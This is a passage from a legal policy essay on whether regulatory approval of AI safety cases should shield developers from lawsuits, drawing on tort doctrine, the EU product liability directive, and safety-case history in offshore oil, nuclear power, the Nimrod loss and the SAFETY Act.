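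To meet the British standard, Marlow would have had to list the second pharmacy filter in its safety case, state the filter's cost and the injuries it would prevent, and explain why it hadn't bought one. At $150,000 a year, the filter was cheap enough that Marlow would have had no good explanation. Northgate could then have refused approval, and Hale might not have been hurt.

### What custom and compliance prove

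Courts already have to decide how much it helps a defendant to have done what its industry does, or what a regulator requires.

The leading American case on custom is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radios, so their masters missed a forecast that would have sent them into shelter. Only one tug company supplied its boats with radios, but the court still held the tugs liable. Judge Hand wrote that courts must decide what care requires, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

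Approval from an auditor that accepts whatever leading developers do would therefore be weak evidence of reasonable care. A jury could decide that Calder should have run the test that compares doses before and after an edit, even if none of its rivals had, provided the test was cheap and reliable.

Britain's HSE tells its inspectors not to treat a precaution as compulsory merely because a few companies have adopted it. Hand was stricter, and thought that the few with radios were right and "the others too slack". A safe harbour that borrowed the British standard would have to choose between these approaches. Hand's is better for AI, because developers often discover a useful precaution long before any regulator recognises it as good practice.

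Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that, even without a safe harbour, voluntary guidance such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework can already influence what courts consider reasonable. A developer that ignored the framework might have to explain why, although following it would not guarantee a successful defence.

American courts treat regulations in much the same way. Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, quotes the rule from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Under this rule, a court should consider a product's compliance with a safety regulation, but only for the risks that the regulation was meant to reduce, and compliance doesn't rule out a finding that the product was defective. The usual reason is that most regulations set only a minimum. In a 1995 case, for example, a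 widow blamed her husband's death in a plane crash on the lack of shoulder harnesses. New Mexico's supreme court, in an opinion by Ransom, held that she could prove a design defect without showing that the manufacturer had broken any regulation.

Geistfeld argues that compliance should be a complete defence when a regulator has considered all the relevant risks and feasible precautions and has chosen what it believes is the best level of safety. A court should not then let the plaintiff win by pointing to a precaution that the regulator rejected. This is a good argument for giving weight to a thorough approval. If Calder's auditor had studied the comparison test and found that it caused more errors than it caught, a jury would have good reason to defer to the auditor. But the auditor never asked about the test, so the jury has no expert judgment to defer to.

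Courts should defer less to a private auditor, even a thorough one, than to the regulator Geistfeld describes. Geistfeld explains that judges defer to legislatures and agencies partly because of their expertise and partly out of respect for another branch of government. A private auditor may have the expertise, but it isn't part of the government, and the developer pays its fees.

In Pennsylvania, jurors in a strict product liability case may never hear that the product complied with safety standards. *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (Mundy, 2023) concerned a man who fell through a collapsing scaffold. The trial judge excluded evidence that the scaffold met federal and industry standards, and lawyers covered its certification stickers before the jurors inspected it. The jury awarded $2.5m. The state supreme court upheld the exclusion because a seller can be strictly liable even if it took all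 possible care. The manufacturer complained that this put Pennsylvania in a small minority of states. Unless a legislature changed the rule, Pennsylvania courts would probably exclude an approved safety case from such trials too.

### The new European rules

European Union law treats complying with the rules and being safe as separate questions. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers defective products that companies put on the market after December 8, 2026. It defines software as a product, so European courts should have less trouble than American ones in applying product liability to a chatbot. Hale would need to prove that the assistant was less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires, and that this caused her injury, but she would not need to prove that Marlow was careless.

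If a claimant shows that an AI assistant broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent injuries like hers, the court must presume that the assistant was defective. Compliance creates no matching presumption that the assistant was safe. It is only one of the circumstances the court considers.

The directive does contain a defence with a misleadingly similar name, which frees a company from liability if compliance with legal requirements caused the defect. If a privacy law had forbidden Marlow to ask customers what other medicines they took, and the assistant gave Hale bad advice as a result, Marlow might have this defence. An auditor's approval of a design that Marlow chose for itself would not be enough.

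Marlow could also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Under the directive's recitals, the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company knew. Marlow's safety case would undermine this defence, as it would a claim that Hale's injury was unforeseeable.

A safety case could be more useful to Marlow as evidence about the assistant itself. When a technology's complexity makes a claim excessively hard to prove, the court must presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, once the claimant shows that this is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works internally. Marlow may rebut the presumption, and good test results would help it do so.

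European countries can't offer developers an American-style safe harbour from these claims. The directive forbids national laws that limit or exclude a company's liability to the injured person, which rules out immunity and an affirmative defence. It also forbids countries from making its rules more or less strict, so a presumption that an approved product is safe would probably be unlawful too. A country could still create a safe harbour for claims that the directive doesn't cover, such as a negligence suit by a business that lost money in a cyberattack.

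### A safety case about the wrong danger

Suppose Marlow's general-purpose model has an approved safety case about billion-dollar cyberattacks. A 19-year-old who has talked to the model every night for months dies by suicide. His parents sue Marlow for negligence, arguing that the model should have ended the conversations and told him where to get help. Marlow's lawyers respond by citing the safety case's approval.

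That safety case does not address suicide. But if the statute presumes that the developer of "an approved model" took reasonable care, the parents have to overcome that presumption even though nobody examined the danger.

This mismatch would be common if approvals used the definition of catastrophic risk in the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill. That definition covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1bn in damage, so sixty separate suicides over a year would not meet it. The bill also lets states keep laws that protect minors from AI, which suggests that its sponsors did not expect the federal review to deal with such cases.

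Geistfeld's analysis shows why a careful decision about one danger may be the wrong decision overall. Suppose a monitoring system costs $8m and prevents $5m of expected harm from cyberattacks and $5m of expected harm to vulnerable users. An auditor who considers only cyberattacks can reasonably let Marlow do without the system, since it costs more than the harm it prevents. A jury has to count both harms, and the Hand formula then requires the system because it prevents $10m of expected harm for $8m.

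Courts have long dealt with mismatches like this. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a statute required some ships to carry radio transmitters so that they could call for help. The court found that the statute did not bear on the case, because the tugs had needed receivers to hear the weather forecast. The same principle applies when a company breaks a safety statute. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), the violation proves negligence only if the statute was designed to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect the class of people that includes the victim.

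A safe harbour should have both limits. Connecticut's evidence rule already has a version of the first limit, because the claim must relate to a risk within the approved scope. The second would matter for the pharmacy assistant, whose safety case covers only adults. If a 15-year-old got round the age check, the approval should not count against the child's family.

The decision is harder when the safety case only partly covers the harm in the lawsuit. Marlow might argue that the safeguards its testers attacked 30,000 times should also have caught the young man's messages. That is relevant only if some of the tests resembled months of conversation with a suicidal person. If they were all requests for help with hacking, the judge should probably keep the approval out of the trial, because jurors may give it more weight than it deserves. In the Pennsylvania scaffold case, the jurors asked while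 deliberating whether the federal safety agency inspects every product on the market.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* supports compulsory federal review of catastrophic risks alongside voluntary state schemes for everyday risks, such as a chatbot steering a teenager towards self-harm. This division is reasonable, but a model could pass the federal review without undergoing a state one, and courts would have to distinguish between the two approvals.

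### When the safety case helps the plaintiff

A safety case has to describe the residual risk, and an injured person's lawyer will want to read that passage to the jury.

*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, which a California appeals court decided in 1981, shows how a company's own safety tests can be used as evidence against it. A Ford Pinto stalled on a motorway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver died and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. The jury heard that Ford's crash tests had exposed the weakness of the fuel system, and that some of the possible fixes cost only a few dollars a car. It awarded $125m in punitive damages, which the trial judge reduced to $3.5m.

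Under the Hand formula, companies should weigh the cost of precautions against the injuries they would prevent. Yet a company that writes this calculation down can look as if it put a price on its customers' lives. Developers may reasonably fear that jurors will punish them for that, even when the calculation is right.

Still, Ford's main problem was that it knew about cheap fixes and didn't make them. Suppose Marlow's safety case shows that it considered the second filter and rejected it. If the filter cost $150,000 a year and would have prevented $270,000 of harm, that record may be Hale's best evidence. If the filter cost $1m a year, the record would help Marlow show that its decision was reasonable.

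Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough records reduce a responsible developer's exposure to liability. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of how a company manages risk can reduce liability. That is probably true of developers whose records show good decisions, but a developer that expects to find problems still has the reason Ramakrishnan identified for not looking for them.

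### Whether to keep safety documents out of court

One answer is a privilege, a rule that lets a company withhold certain documents in a lawsuit. If Marlow knew that Hale's lawyers could never read its safety case, it would have less reason to leave out bad results, and Northgate would have a better chance of catching dangerous faults, which could prevent some injuries. Nobody appears to have tested whether such a privilege would make AI developers more candid.

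The harm to victims is easier to see. Without the safety case, Hale's only evidence is a chat log and a hospital bill. She doesn't know how often the filter fails or that a second filter was available, so she could easily lose a claim she ought to win.

The FRONTIER Act limits public access to IVO reports but does not make them privileged. It lets developers remove trade secrets and details of their safeguards from the public versions, and it exempts the government's copies from freedom of information requests. The largest developers and their IVOs must keep the full reports and supporting materials for at least five years, and the bill does not prevent a court from ordering them to give these to someone like Hale.

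European courts will have a stronger power to obtain evidence under the European Union's directive. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. If the company fails to disclose what the court orders, the court must presume that the product was defective. Because judges can protect trade secrets by redacting documents or restricting who may attend a hearing, confidentiality is a weak reason for a privilege. The argument for one has to be that it encourages candour.

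Combining a full privilege with a safe harbour would be especially unfair, because Marlow could show the court its approval while withholding the safety case that Northgate approved. Hale would have no good way to check whether the safety case covered her question, or whether Marlow had misled its auditor. A developer that relies on an approval in court should have to disclose the safety case, the evidence behind it and the auditor's objections.

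A narrower privilege might be worth having. It could cover frank opinions written for the review, such as an internal critic's dissenting report, but not test results, records of past failures or the list of precautions that the developer considered. It would still need an exception for warnings that managers ignored. If Calder's engineer had requested a comparison test in a dissenting report rather than an email, the patient's family would need that report to prove recklessness.

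The argument from candour is also weaker when developers have no choice about what to measure. If a statute requires Marlow to test its filter and report the results, Marlow can't protect itself by staying ignorant. The EU directive has a similar rule for record-keeping. Under its recitals, a court should presume that a product is defective if the law requires it to log information about its own operation and it can't. In a voluntary scheme, the safe harbour already rewards developers for telling the auditor the truth, so adding a broad privilege would further disadvantage victims to encourage the same candour.

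## Safety cases in oil, nuclear power and military aviation

People who want safety cases for AI usually point out that engineers in older industries have written them for decades. Clymer and colleagues count six such industries in Britain. The British record also includes an aircraft fire that killed 14 people after an independent adviser had signed off the aircraft's safety case.

### Piper Alpha and the offshore rules

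On July 6, 1988, gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. The day shift had taken a safety valve off a pump for maintenance, and the night shift started the pump without knowing the valve was missing. Neighbouring platforms fed the fire by continuing to send oil and gas into pipelines connected to Piper Alpha, and 167 people died.

British law already required private certifiers to inspect offshore platforms and certify them as fit for use, but checking the steel and valves would not necessarily reveal that one shift had failed to tell the next what it had dismantled.

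Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. Among many other changes, he recommended that each installation have a safety case and that a regulator accept it before operations began. Parliament's regulations followed in 1992, and operators finished putting the system in place in November 1995, according to *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996). The government issued new versions of the regulations in 2005 and 2015.

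The operator of a production platform, or the owner of a mobile drilling rig, submits the safety case to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The case describes the installation and how the company manages it. It must show that the company has identified the hazards that could cause a major accident and has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE also asks to be told about a new production platform at the early design stage, when changes are still cheap.

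In the early years HSE reviewed each case in two stages, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*. Staff first checked that the case contained enough information to assess, then specialists examined it in detail. If they found a problem that might prevent acceptance, they sent the company an "issue note". HSE would not reject the case until the company had had a chance to resolve it.

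HSE's guidance for inspectors, *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, describes acceptance of a safety case as a professional judgement and warns that it does not mean the installation is safe. The company remains responsible for the installation's safety. According to HSE's *Thorough Reviews*, the company must review the whole case at least every five years, and if it makes a major change between reviews, HSE assesses only the parts of the case that the change affects.

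A company can operate once its safety case is accepted, but it then commits an offence if it doesn't follow the safety procedures in that case. There are narrow exceptions, such as an emergency in which following the procedures would be dangerous. If the same rule applied to Marlow, switching off the pharmacy filter would be a crime as well as a reason to lose legal protection.

### Did the North Sea become safer?

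Safety cases probably made offshore oil production safer, but we can't tell from the data how much of the improvement came from them. Gas leaks would be the best measure, because they are common enough to count and can lead to another disaster like Piper Alpha. But companies began reporting them systematically only in 1992, as a result of the same inquiry that recommended safety cases, so there is no good earlier figure to compare against. The accident statistics that *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* cites in defence of safety cases start in the late 1990s, several years too late for a before-and-after comparison.

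Britain has not had another offshore disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, but this is fairly weak evidence that the reforms worked. Suppose the chance of such a disaster was 1 in 20 each year before the reforms. If the reforms had no effect, the chance of having none in the 31 years since the end of 1995 would be 0.95^31, or about one in five.

Many other things changed at about the same time. Responsibility for offshore safety moved from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to HSE. The government replaced detailed technical rules with broader ones that set goals (Barrell, 1992). Operators had to fit emergency shutdown valves to their pipelines, and these would have made a direct difference on Piper Alpha. A fall in leaks or deaths could have come from any of these changes, or from the shock of the disaster.

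The remaining evidence is mostly about what people in the industry thought. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* drew on surveys of senior managers and offshore workers. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found "good support" for the view that the regulations improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some organisations had never thought about their operations in such a structured way. Opinions on safety culture were more mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

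Vectra's first finding is encouraging for AI because it suggests that a company can learn from writing a safety case, whoever reviews it. But a company gets that benefit from any serious safety case, with or without protection from lawsuits.

### Nuclear licences

Nuclear safety cases are older. *Introduction to Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011) begins their history with the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale in Britain. A company needs a licence to run a nuclear site in Britain, and its conditions require the company to produce safety cases, according to guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR).

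The main difference from offshore oil is that the nuclear regulator can hold a project at several stages. A company may need permission to start construction, then to bring in nuclear fuel, then to start the reactor, and it supports each step with a safety case. The company must also have a committee of qualified people, including some from outside the company, to advise it on important safety questions.

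OpenAI's proposal for safety documents before a training run continues is closer to this staged review than Marlow's single approval before release is. But a reactor takes years to build and then changes slowly, so the regulator has time to examine each stage. Ball observed that AI developers update their models almost every week, and nobody could run a nuclear-style review at that speed.

### The Nimrod safety case

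The Nimrod was a British military reconnaissance aircraft based on the Comet, a 1940s airliner. On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds the crew received a warning of fire in the bomb bay and a warning of smoke. They sent a mayday call and turned towards Kandahar. Six minutes after the first fire warning, the pilot of another aircraft saw XV230 explode, as Haddon-Cave (2013) recounts in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. All 14 people on board died.

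Fuel had escaped, most likely by overflowing during the refuelling, and touched a pipe carrying air at about 400 degrees. The fire was in a compartment that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic extinguisher.

Manufacturers had built the danger into the aircraft over 20 years. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original hot-air duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added a second duct in about 1979 and permanent mid-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. Both companies were predecessors of BAE Systems, the defence manufacturer that the Ministry of Defence later hired to write most of the safety case, so BAE was looking for flaws in designs it had inherited.

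Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister and later a judge, investigated the loss for two years and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. Its summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames three organisations for the safety case.

BAE did the first two phases of the work and left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a fire where fuel could meet the hot duct, was both. At meetings in 2004 to hand over the work, BAE gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately didn't disclose how much remained.

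QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The person it sent to the critical meeting hadn't been properly briefed and asked no intelligent questions. QinetiQ then signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports.

The ministry's own Nimrod team, the customer, gave the project to a fairly junior employee, didn't read the reports carefully and also signed off the work. The team then had to deal with the hazards BAE had left open, and classed H73 as "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's former leader, Baber, told the inquest that the explosion had been graded "improbable" and should have been graded higher, which would have led to further action.

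The exercise took almost four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

#### Why nobody caught it

The people involved in the Nimrod safety case assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. In November 2004, while they were still working on it, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, but even then they didn't re-examine whether the aircraft was safe.

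As AI developers release more models without a catastrophe, they could fall into the same habit and rely too heavily on the last model's record as evidence about the next one. That record is worth something, but on the Nimrod the dangerous combination of fuel and heat had existed for years before it killed anyone.

According to Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), the engineers and aircrew who worked with the Nimrod every day had no part in its safety case, and very few knew it existed. The equivalent people for Calder's agent are the hospital's nurses and pharmacists. They know which dosing errors happen and which ones somebody usually notices, and an auditor who talks only to Calder's engineers won't learn this.

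The Nimrod safety case is the closest known precedent for the failure of an approved AI safety case, though an imperfect one. It was meant to justify an old design, while an AI developer can still change a new one. QinetiQ was also working for the ministry, not for BAE, and still approved reports it hadn't read. In most AI proposals the developer hires the auditor, which gives the auditor a further reason to be lenient.

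#### What changed afterwards

Haddon-Cave didn't want to abolish safety cases and has called them "invaluable" when people use them properly. The review proposed that the armed forces and their regulator write them instead of the manufacturer, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The documents were to be short and easy to understand. They would also have a new name, "Risk Cases", to remind everyone that the purpose was to manage risk and not to assume safety. (Clymer and colleagues use "risk case" for something different, an outsider's argument that the system is dangerous.)

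In a statement that December, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including an independent authority for military airworthiness. BAE Systems (2009) accepted full responsibility for its failings and apologised. The new name didn't last, but the Military Aviation Authority's *Regulatory Article 1205* still requires safety cases built from claims, arguments and evidence.

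Haddon-Cave also pointed out that the problems weren't limited to the armed forces. Lord Cullen, whose report on Piper Alpha had brought safety cases to the North Sea, later led the inquiry into the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. He heard that railway companies left their safety cases to consultants and that auditors tended to "chase paper trails". One former railway inspector testified that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

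California's SB 813 could produce audits of the same kind, because it defines an audit as a check on a company's internal controls. An auditor could confirm that a developer has a procedure for listing hazards, and that staff filled in the list, without noticing that 40% of the entries are still open.

### Nancy Leveson's objections

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who specialises in the safety of complex systems. She advised the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, when a drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing an enormous oil spill. Many people then wanted America to copy the British system. After studying that system, Leveson (2011) argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that America should not copy it. She summarised her reasons in a 2014 message to a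 mailing list for safety engineers.

One reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what you already believe. Engineers asked to argue that their system is safe will look for reasons why it is. Leveson adds that reviewers have the same bias, because they start from the company's argument. The Nimrod safety case fits this description well, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) notes that Leveson's criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's.

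Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that confirmation bias is a real danger. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who work on safety cases at the University of York, call the criticism credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research finding that writing a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible. Wilkinson, who spent ten years regulating offshore oil for HSE, replies that this is why Britain and Australia have a strong regulator to challenge each case, and complains that Leveson's paper says too little about the regulator's role.

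Ladkin (2014), writing on the same mailing list, asked why, if confirmation bias was such a big problem, the engineers who review airliner designs in America didn't suffer badly from it. Many of those engineers work for the manufacturers. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 have since cast doubt on the question's premise.

A safe harbour would make the bias worse, because the company would be arguing for its own legal protection as well as for its product. It would also replace Wilkinson's strong regulator with a private auditor. Defenders of the British system therefore can't extend their answer to AI safe harbours unless they know that the auditor will challenge the company as hard as HSE does.

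#### Who can review the argument?

Leveson also doubts that regulators can find the experts they need. An inspector enforcing detailed rules checks whether the company has followed them, but an inspector reviewing a safety case has to judge whatever argument and method of analysis the company chooses. Leveson says she doesn't know many people who could do that job well, and she doesn't count herself among them.

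Leveson describes meeting a European regulator who relied on companies' calculations of accident probabilities because their systems had become too complex for the regulator to understand. Leveson asked how the regulator could tell whether the calculations were reasonable without understanding the designs, and the regulator had no answer.

This objection is even stronger for AI, because developers often can't explain their models' behaviour either. Leveson's regulator would have had to take on trust a figure like Marlow's estimate that one successful attempt in 1,000 would lead to a billion-dollar attack.

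Leveson proposes detailed rules based on past accidents instead. She says the industries with the best safety records, such as civil aviation, rely on such rules and not on safety cases. (AI papers that list aviation among the industries using safety cases are right about British military aircraft, but regulators certify airliners mainly against detailed requirements.) Wilkinson answers that offshore installations are too varied for rules alone, and that Cullen recommended both.

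Wilkinson's position in that argument is stronger for AI, because there have been too few serious AI accidents to write a good rulebook from, and the technology changes too fast for one to last. But regulators could still set a few fixed rules as a minimum for every safety case. If it is clear that medical record software should compare every dose before and after an edit, a regulator can require it rather than rely on Calder to think of it.

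#### Is there evidence that safety cases work?

There is little evidence on how well safety cases work. Leveson complained that their supporters had never collected scientific evidence that safety cases work better than other kinds of regulation. Wilkinson concedes that there are few rigorous studies, and explains that major accidents are rare and that it's hard to prove a safety case prevented one. Buhl and colleagues, who want safety cases for AI, also admit that there is little empirical evidence, but add that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective.

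Leveson overstated the evidence against safety cases when she wrote in a 2011 paper that some industries that use them, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson found no source for this in the paper and thinks the North Sea figures contradict it. Drilling for oil is also more dangerous than many other jobs, so a high accident rate wouldn't show that safety cases were to blame.

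The lack of evidence that safety cases work matters more if approval brings legal protection. HSE can require safety cases because they seem sensible, and if they do little good, companies have mainly wasted money on paperwork. If legislators grant legal protection in exchange for safety cases that do little good, injured people lose their claims and get little in return.

### Accredited auditors in American waters

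America didn't copy the British system after Deepwater Horizon. One reason Leveson gives is a shortage of inspectors. In 2014 Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as installations, and Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 installations. Two American agencies shared about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or roughly one for every 58.

The American government instead required each offshore operator to have a safety and environmental management system, a set of procedures for tasks such as analysing hazards, training workers and investigating accidents. A 2013 rule added audits of the operators by outside auditors. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, the federal agency that regulates offshore drilling, approves a body that accredits these auditors.

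This is the existing arrangement closest to the one AI legislators have in mind, with an additional private layer. The accreditation body is the Center for Offshore Safety, which the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobbying group, founded after the disaster. Under the 2013 rule, the leader of each audit has to be independent of the operator, but the rest of the team can include the operator's employees.

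The auditors also have an easier question to answer than HSE. They check whether the operator has the required procedures and follows them, and nobody has to write or accept an argument that a particular rig is safe enough.

It is hard to say whether the audits have worked. The Center for Offshore Safety publishes safety figures reported by its member companies, but those companies chose to join, and there is no similar group of unaudited operators to compare them with. The government also introduced stricter rules on controlling wells after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, so a fall in accidents wouldn't necessarily be due to the audits, and nobody appears to have separated the two effects. As with the 31 quiet years in the North Sea, the absence of a second such disaster doesn't prove much.

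The compulsory audits of American oil companies show that a government with too few inspectors of its own can set up a system of accredited private auditors without offering companies protection from lawsuits. This weakens the claim that legislators have to offer a legal reward to get companies reviewed. However, oil companies already needed federal permission to drill, which gave the government leverage over them that it doesn't have over AI developers.

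### What acceptance is worth in court

None of these systems makes approval a defence to a civil suit. If a worker is injured on a North Sea platform, the operator can't end the lawsuit by showing that HSE accepted its safety case. Either side can use the safety case, but only as evidence. An American operator that passes its audit gets no immunity either. The limits on what nuclear operators must pay after an accident come from separate liability laws, not from a regulator's approval of a safety case.

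These industries are therefore precedents for AI proposals to have safety cases written and reviewed, but not for giving up the right to sue in return. When HSE accepts a bad safety case, people injured as a result can still go to court, but under a strong safe harbour the auditor's mistake would also defeat their claim. The auditor would therefore have to be more reliable than a reviewer whose approval leaves the right to sue intact.

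Suppose an AI developer did what BAE did, in a state where an auditor's approval was an affirmative defence. The developer left 40% of the hazards open but implied at a meeting that the work was complete. The auditor signed without reading the report, and one of the open hazards killed someone. The family's best hope would be an exception for developers that mislead their auditors, like the one in Connecticut's law. But the developer might answer that the report disclosed the open hazards. The court would then have to decide whether a developer can mislead an auditor about a report the auditor never read.

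A legislature could avoid that argument by making the protection depend on the review as well as the signature. The auditor would have to record what evidence it examined and how the developer resolved each open hazard, and without that record the approval would have no effect in court. Developers would then have reason to avoid an auditor that signs without reading.

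## Industries where approval limits lawsuits

In a few industries, American law protects a company from lawsuits once its product has passed a review. Sellers of anti-terrorism products get the strongest protection.

### The SAFETY Act

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, companies that made products such as bomb detectors worried that lawsuits over one missed bomb could bankrupt them. Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002 to keep them in the market. The Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023), lets a company ask the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to review a product or service designed to prevent terrorism or limit its harm. If DHS approves it and terrorists later strike a place where it is in use, the law limits what victims can recover from the seller.

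The lower level of approval is a designation. DHS considers, among other things, how useful the product is, how large the seller's liability could be, and whether the seller would probably keep it off the market without protection. The seller has to buy as much liability insurance as DHS specifies, and the victims of an attack together can't collect more than that amount from the seller. They can't get punitive damages, and courts reduce their awards by whatever the victims have already received from other sources, such as their own insurers.

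The higher level, certification, adds a presumption that the government contractor defence applies. Courts developed that defence for companies that build equipment to government specifications, because it seemed wrong to make the builder pay for the government's design choices. Congress extended it to certified products that sellers design themselves and sell to private customers such as stadiums.

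Victims can rebut the presumption only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in the information the seller gave DHS during the review. DHS has advised that a seller needs only the certificate as evidence to claim the presumption, according to *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (Biagini, 2015). A seller that discovers a deadly fault a year after certification and tells nobody would apparently keep its defence, because it told DHS the truth during the review.

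Suppose a stadium's scanner misses a bomb because the manufacturer skipped an obvious test, and the victims' losses come to $400m. Without approval, the manufacturer could owe the full amount. With a designation, it owes at most the $50m of insurance that DHS required it to carry. With certification, it owes nothing unless it deceived DHS, and its insurer probably pays nothing either.

The cap also gives a seller less reason to be careful. If the law capped liability at $500m, the solvent developer in the earlier $2bn example would face the same costs as the judgment-proof one and would take only the precautions that reviewers demanded.

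Before certifying a product, DHS must review its design comprehensively and decide whether it will perform as intended, matches the seller's specifications and is safe to use. The seller must carry out safety and hazard analyses and give them to DHS. Together, these analyses could come close to a safety case, though a government department reviews them rather than a private auditor.

DHS approved three technologies in 2004, 46 in 2005 and 84 in 2006, according to Nextgov's *Safety Act awards continue, although slower* (2007). The total had reached 240 by the end of 2008, according to FCW's *DHS approved 65 technologies under Safety Act* (2009), and DHS has since counted more than 1,200. It approved 75 in 2025, according to UAS Vision's *DHS Science and Technology Directorate*, and most host stadiums for the 2026 football World Cup had protection for their security programmes.

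These numbers support Dean Ball's view that companies will volunteer for review if the legal reward is large enough, but they don't show that the reward was necessary. The World Cup stadiums would very likely have had security even if DHS had refused them legal protection. Still, unlike the main AI proposals, the Act directs officials to consider whether a product needs protection to reach the market.

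Some of the approved products use AI. DHS has designated Evolv eXpedite, which screens bags with AI, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express* (2026). DHS has also given ROC Watch, which looks for guns and recognises faces in video, a temporary designation for products still being tested. That designation also protects ROC's customers, and the company expects it to speed up sales, according to Biometric Update's *ROC Watch gets new liability protections with DHS DT&E designation*.

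A designation doesn't prove everything a company says about its product. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Evolv of misleading schools and other customers about how well its Express scanner distinguished weapons from harmless objects. Evolv settled the case.

### MGM sues the victims

On October 1, 2017, a gunman in the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas fired into a music festival and killed 58 people. More than 4,400 people brought claims against the hotel's owner, MGM Resorts, according to *MGM Resorts Negotiates Settlement of Mass Shooting Litigation*, an account by MGM's law firm, Munger, Tolles & Olson.

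MGM responded in July 2018 by suing victims in federal court. According to Fortune's *MGM Sues Las Vegas Shooting Victims* (2018), it sought a ruling that it owed them nothing and did not ask them for money. MGM relied on DHS's approval of its security contractor, Contemporary Services Corporation (CSC), rather than an approval of its own, according to Pashkoff's *MGM Asserts the Las Vegas Shooting Was an Act of Terrorism* (2018).

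The Act creates a federal claim for injuries from a terrorist attack. According to CLM, MGM argued that victims could bring this claim only against CSC, the seller of the approved service, and not against the company that hired it. CSC had worked at the festival, while the gunman fired from MGM's hotel.

MGM also had to show that the shooting was an act of terrorism. The Act's definition covers unlawful acts that harm people in the United States with weapons intended to cause mass injury, and it doesn't mention motive. But the secretary of homeland security has to determine that an attack qualifies, and no secretary had done so. In the ABA Journal article *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law to sue Las Vegas mass shooting victims*, the lawyer Brian Finch said that the case was the Act's first test in 15 years and that MGM was reading the Act far too broadly.

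The courts never decided the question. MGM used the Act to move victims' lawsuits from state to federal court, where it probably expected less sympathy for the victims, according to The Conversation's *MGM is suing the victims of the worst mass shooting in US history*. It then settled nearly all the claims, for up to $800m. The threat of immunity may have lowered that figure, but nobody outside the negotiations can know by how much.

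An AI law could have the same gap if it doesn't specify whether Marlow's approval also covers the pharmacy chain. Letting a secretary decide after an attack whether the protection applies is also a poor model, because it leaves companies with the uncertainty that Ball wanted a safe harbour to remove.

### Medical devices

The best evidence on approval and lawsuits comes from medical devices, because the law has two routes to market and courts treat them differently.

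A manufacturer of a new high-risk device, such as a replacement heart valve, may need premarket approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The manufacturer submits every relevant study, the full design, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. The FDA approves the device only if it finds reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Afterwards the manufacturer needs permission for any change that affects safety and must report deaths and serious injuries.

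Clearance, the lighter route, only requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. In the 1980s the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on an approval and 20 hours on a clearance, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996).

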